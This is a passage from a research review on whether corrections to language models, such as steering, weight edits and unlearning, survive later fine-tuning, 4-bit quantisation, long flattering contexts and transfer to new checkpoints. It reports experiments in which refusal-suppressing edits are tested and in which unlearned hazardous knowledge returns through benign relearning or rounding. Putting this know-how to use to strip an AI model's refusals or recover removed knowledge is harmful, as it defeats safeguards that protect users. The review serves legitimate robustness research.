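Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made two such edits to five instruction-tuned models, one that suppressed refusals of harmful requests and one that shortened replies. They then trained all the weights further, with either 1,024 steps of SFT on a general instruction dataset or about 420 steps of RLHF. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate, then the average reply length in tokens.

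| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% / 82 | 8% / 53 | 63% / 53 | 8% / 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% / 170 | 1% / 85 | 51% / 70 | 1% / 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% / 130 | 4% / 76 | 45% / 64 | 3% / 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% / 31 | 12% / 17 | 86% / 27 | 14% / 15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% / 127 | 4% / 72 | 62% / 128 | 10% / 75 |

On average, SFT undid 69% of the refusal edit and RLHF undid 2%. Glass and colleagues attribute the reversal under SFT to its training data, about 0.1% of which consisted of refusals. This is worrying for someone correcting flattery, because a dataset of assistant replies could easily contain more than 0.1% flattery. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the results don't show that RLHF generally undoes less of an edit than SFT.

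Of the edits tested, the brevity edit is the closest to a correction for padding. It survived SFT in the three Llama models, but SOLAR lost all of it and Qwen lost most of it. Refusals also returned most strongly in Qwen and SOLAR, where the researchers had used a milder, layer-by-layer version of the refusal edit. But they used that version of the brevity edit in all five models, so the difference more likely lies in the models themselves. Every test prompt asked for a very brief summary, so the summary lengths measure how well a model follows that instruction, not how much it pads by default.

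Across all 20 runs, further training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit's change to the weights, even where the old behaviour had fully returned. Glass and colleagues infer that the models recovered the behaviour by other routes, though they did not trace them. If so, a developer can't confirm that a correction has lasted by inspecting the weights, and repeating the same edit may not help. Glass and colleagues prefer steering at inference time where possible, because the developer can recompute the steering vector after each round of training.

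In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that reversion is a general tendency, which they call elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a compressor of all its training data. Adding a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times faster. However, the theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas real fine-tuning comes after the earlier training.

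Two experiments support the idea. In the first, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on replies from later ones and later checkpoints on replies from earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier replies gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable replies.

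In the second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more safe or positive text started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then slowed. The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

The second set of examples directly taught the opposite behaviour, so this was a harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning. Elasticity can also help a correction, because a habit that came from preference tuning should itself fade as the model drifts back towards its pretraining. However, the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured in OLMo 3 did not fade during later reinforcement learning. A short correction may be especially fragile because it uses the least data.

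*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. It links reversion to examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training targets. A developer could check new data for such examples before fine-tuning a corrected model on it.

### Unlearned material that returns

Training on harmless data can also bring back material that a model has unlearned, which researchers call benign relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of data does this. They took a Llama-2-7B model that had learned TOFU's invented authors and made it unlearn 10 of them. They then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets and asked it for the forgotten authors' names. The first dataset contained other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces.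 The second asked for names with the same wording, but only for authors the model had not unlearned.

Training on the similarly worded questions restored more names than training on the related facts under all three unlearning methods tested, including gradient ascent and NPO. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, even long training on the related facts restored no names, but a few updates on the similarly worded questions restored some. Similarity to the forgotten questions and answers, measured by counting character edits on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.45 for the similarly worded questions and 0.23 for the related facts.

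*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark, found that further training restored more unlearned material when the new data overlapped more with it. But when Yoon and colleagues reran its tests with the same number of training steps for every dataset and recorded the highest recovery at any step, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. On a Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the books. Taking the highest value favours datasets whose results fluctuate, so the rerun may understate the effect of subject matter.

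*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers an explanation for why corrections can fade, based on the same kind of gradient product that determines how far an unlearning update spreads. If the product for a new reply and an unlearned one is positive, training on the new reply partly restores the unlearned one, even if the two share no content. The explanation applies to material a model learned in fine-tuning rather than pretraining, so it fits habits from preference tuning.

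Stylistic habits could be especially easy to relearn, because they consist largely of form. An assistant that has unlearned flattering openings might relearn them from any dataset whose replies open in a similar way. Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the material into many different sentence structures before unlearning it, which reduced relearning, made forgetting faster and did less damage to general performance. A developer could do the same with flattering replies.

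Further training does not always fully restore what a model has unlearned. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge stayed well below their original accuracy after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. By contrast, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that Yi-6B's score on the forgotten material fell from 78.9 to 0 and returned to 78.2 after retraining.

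### What rounding does to small edits

Developers often quantise a model before deployment, storing each weight with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. This rounds the weights to a small set of values. For a group of weights whose largest absolute value is $M$, a common method rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of

$$q = \frac{M}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. Suppose $M$ is 0.8, so that the steps are 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, 4-bit rounding turns both values into 0.3 and erases the edit. Eight-bit rounding keeps them apart, at 0.319 and 0.338.

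Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can undo most of its unlearning. They had a model unlearn the Harry Potter novels, gave it passages from the books and measured how closely its continuations matched the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
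| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At full precision, models trained with the unlearning methods that protect general ability retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, they retained 83%. Two other, more sophisticated rounding methods did no better. Plain gradient ascent seemed to survive rounding, but only because it had destroyed the model.

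Zhang and colleagues blame the small learning rates and retain penalties that unlearning methods use to avoid damage. These keep the weights so close to their old values that rounding maps most of them to the same numbers as before. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. *CACHE-UK* (2026), which concerns edits to individual facts, goes further and treats any edit smaller than one rounding step as completely lost.

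Rounding does not necessarily erase a small edit. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, moving one from 0.34 to 0.36 changes its rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4. If the weights are evenly distributed, an edit of 0.02 has a one-in-five chance of changing the rounded value, and the average change is still 0.02. Rounding therefore concentrates a small edit in a few weights and adds noise. A smaller edit changes fewer rounded weights, and the noise matters more. This may be why results differ between models. In the Yi-6B experiment, 4-bit rounding did not restore the forgotten material.

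A larger learning rate makes an edit more likely to survive. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the material to be forgotten. For NPO with a retain loss, the 4-bit score fell from 66.0 to zero. But applying the same change to gradient ascent cut the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 35% to 0.2%, and the method was very sensitive to its settings.

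Weight mixing could have the same problem. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 0.8 changes each weight by only a fifth of Δ, and Δ is small after DPO. Once quantised, a good mixture may therefore behave much like the quantised tuned model, so a developer should choose λ by testing the quantised mixtures.

Steering avoids this problem when the serving system quantises only the weights, because it then adds the vector to hidden states at higher precision. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, built new steering vectors from the quantised versions of four models. The vectors had cosine similarities with the full-precision ones of 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. Steering towards positive or negative sentiment still worked. For the same steering effect, 8-bit rounding barely increased the loss of maths accuracy caused by steering, while the 4-bit result was inconclusive.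 Rounding alone could do more harm than steering. For example, it lowered one Mistral model's maths score from 54.5% to 36.5%.

Their results on length are less encouraging for correcting padding. Steering could shorten reasoning by only 12% to 30% before the models abruptly stopped producing usable answers.

Bhandari and Wade did not reuse the full-precision vectors on the quantised models. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) used a more elaborate method, which varies the push with the hidden state, and compared fitting it at full precision with fitting it on the quantised model. Either way, the method removed 88% to 92% of toxicity in quantised Gemma and Granite models.

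### When the conversation outweighs the vector

A steering vector pushes equally hard at every token, but a long conversation can push harder. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both effects in Bayesian terms. Steering changes how likely the model considers a behaviour at the outset (its prior), and each example in the context adds evidence. After $N$ examples of the behaviour, its log-odds are

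$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $m$ is the steering strength and $b$ the log-odds without steering or examples. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ set the sizes of the two effects, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, makes each new example count for less than the one before.

Suppose a model flatters 27% of the time ($b = -1$), with $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the evidence grows as $\sqrt{N}$. The table shows how often it flatters when steering shifts the log-odds by different amounts.

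| Flattering replies in the context | No steering | Shift of −3 | Shift of −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 73% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 49 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |

With a shift of −3, the correction looks almost perfect at the start, but after 16 flattering replies the model flatters half the time. In general, the crossover comes at

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

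Doubling the shift postpones it from 16 replies to 49.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with up to 128 example answers that expressed a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards or away from each persona and measured the probability of the yes-or-no answer that matched it. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and its predicted crossovers were nearly as accurate. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, so context may overcome steering sooner in larger models.

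The formula has limits, since at high steering strengths the answers approached 50%, as if the model were guessing, and in one other model steering had no clear effect. The contexts were also unusually one-sided, because every example matched the persona. In a real conversation with a corrected model, most earlier replies would be candid, and by the same logic they should reinforce the correction. The correction is at greater risk if the developer switches steering on late or the user supplies a transcript full of flattery. This account gives no reason to prefer weight edits, because an edit that shifts only the prior would be subject to the same accumulating evidence.

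### Reusing a correction on a later checkpoint

A developer who releases a new version of a model would like to reuse the old correction. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested this for whole fine-tuning updates. The researchers subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 8B base model from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. The new model's score for following instructions rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the official Llama 3.1 Instruct. On hard maths problems it scored only 29.9%, against 50.3% for the official model. The researchers also report that they successfully transferred updates from DPO.

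Transfer failed between more distant checkpoints. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B's pretraining on the same maths data, then added each resulting update to the other checkpoints. The first three checkpoints came from the main stage of pretraining and the last two from a later stage on higher-quality data. The table shows accuracy on school maths for two of the checkpoints that received updates.

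| Source of the update | Added to third checkpoint | Added to fifth checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 24.4% | 65.5% |
| First checkpoint | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| Second checkpoint | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| Third checkpoint | – | 70.3% |
| Fourth checkpoint | 22.6% | 77.1% |
| Fifth checkpoint | 24.0% | – |
| Recipient's own fine-tuning | 60.4% | 75.5% |

The fourth checkpoint's update worked better on the fifth checkpoint than the fifth's own fine-tuning did, but updates from the first two destroyed most of the fifth's maths ability. Applying a flattery direction from an old release to a new one could do similar damage. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) suggests a partial remedy, which is to compute the new model's gradients on a few labelled examples and use their signs to decide which parts of the old update to keep.

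Steering vectors also transfer best between closely related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between the base, instruction-tuned and maths versions of the same Qwen models, and between two versions of a Llama model. Most swaps kept a worthwhile part of the gain.

In an Alignment Forum post, the researchers Ed and Anna took a direction for misalignment from a Qwen2.5-14B model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They projected it out of another copy, which had been fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports, and that copy's share of misaligned replies fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. Both copies started from the same model, so the result doesn't show that the direction would work on the next release.

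*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that the hidden states of models trained separately from the start use coordinates that are rotated relative to each other, and that a vector taken from one model can push another in the wrong direction if it isn't adjusted. The paper recommends fitting the rotation from a batch of activations and applying it to the vector before use. A developer who still has the contrasting replies may find it simpler to build a new vector.

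### Gaps in the tests

Most tests of whether corrections last concern forgotten facts, refusals or personas. None of those described here measures how long a correction lasts in a model that learned to flatter through DPO. A dash in the table means that no direct test seems to exist.

| Correction | Later fine-tuning | 4-bit rounding | Long contexts | Later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing or extrapolating weights | – | – | – | Whole fine-tuning updates only |
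| Subtracting one behaviour's weight direction | – | – | – | Task vectors for skills |
| Projecting out or amplifying a direction in the weights | Refusal and brevity | – | – | – |
| Decoding with the implicit reward | – | – | Second turns only | – |
| Steering activations | Recompute the vector | Sentiment, length and toxicity | Personas | Related models only |
| Unlearning | Facts | Facts | – | – |

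The rows with the most gaps are for methods that use the weight difference or the implicit reward, which are the methods most specific to preference tuning. Some of the missing tests would take little work. For example, a developer who has already mixed two checkpoints can quantise the mixed model and repeat the original evaluation, then fine-tune a copy on ordinary instruction data and repeat it again.
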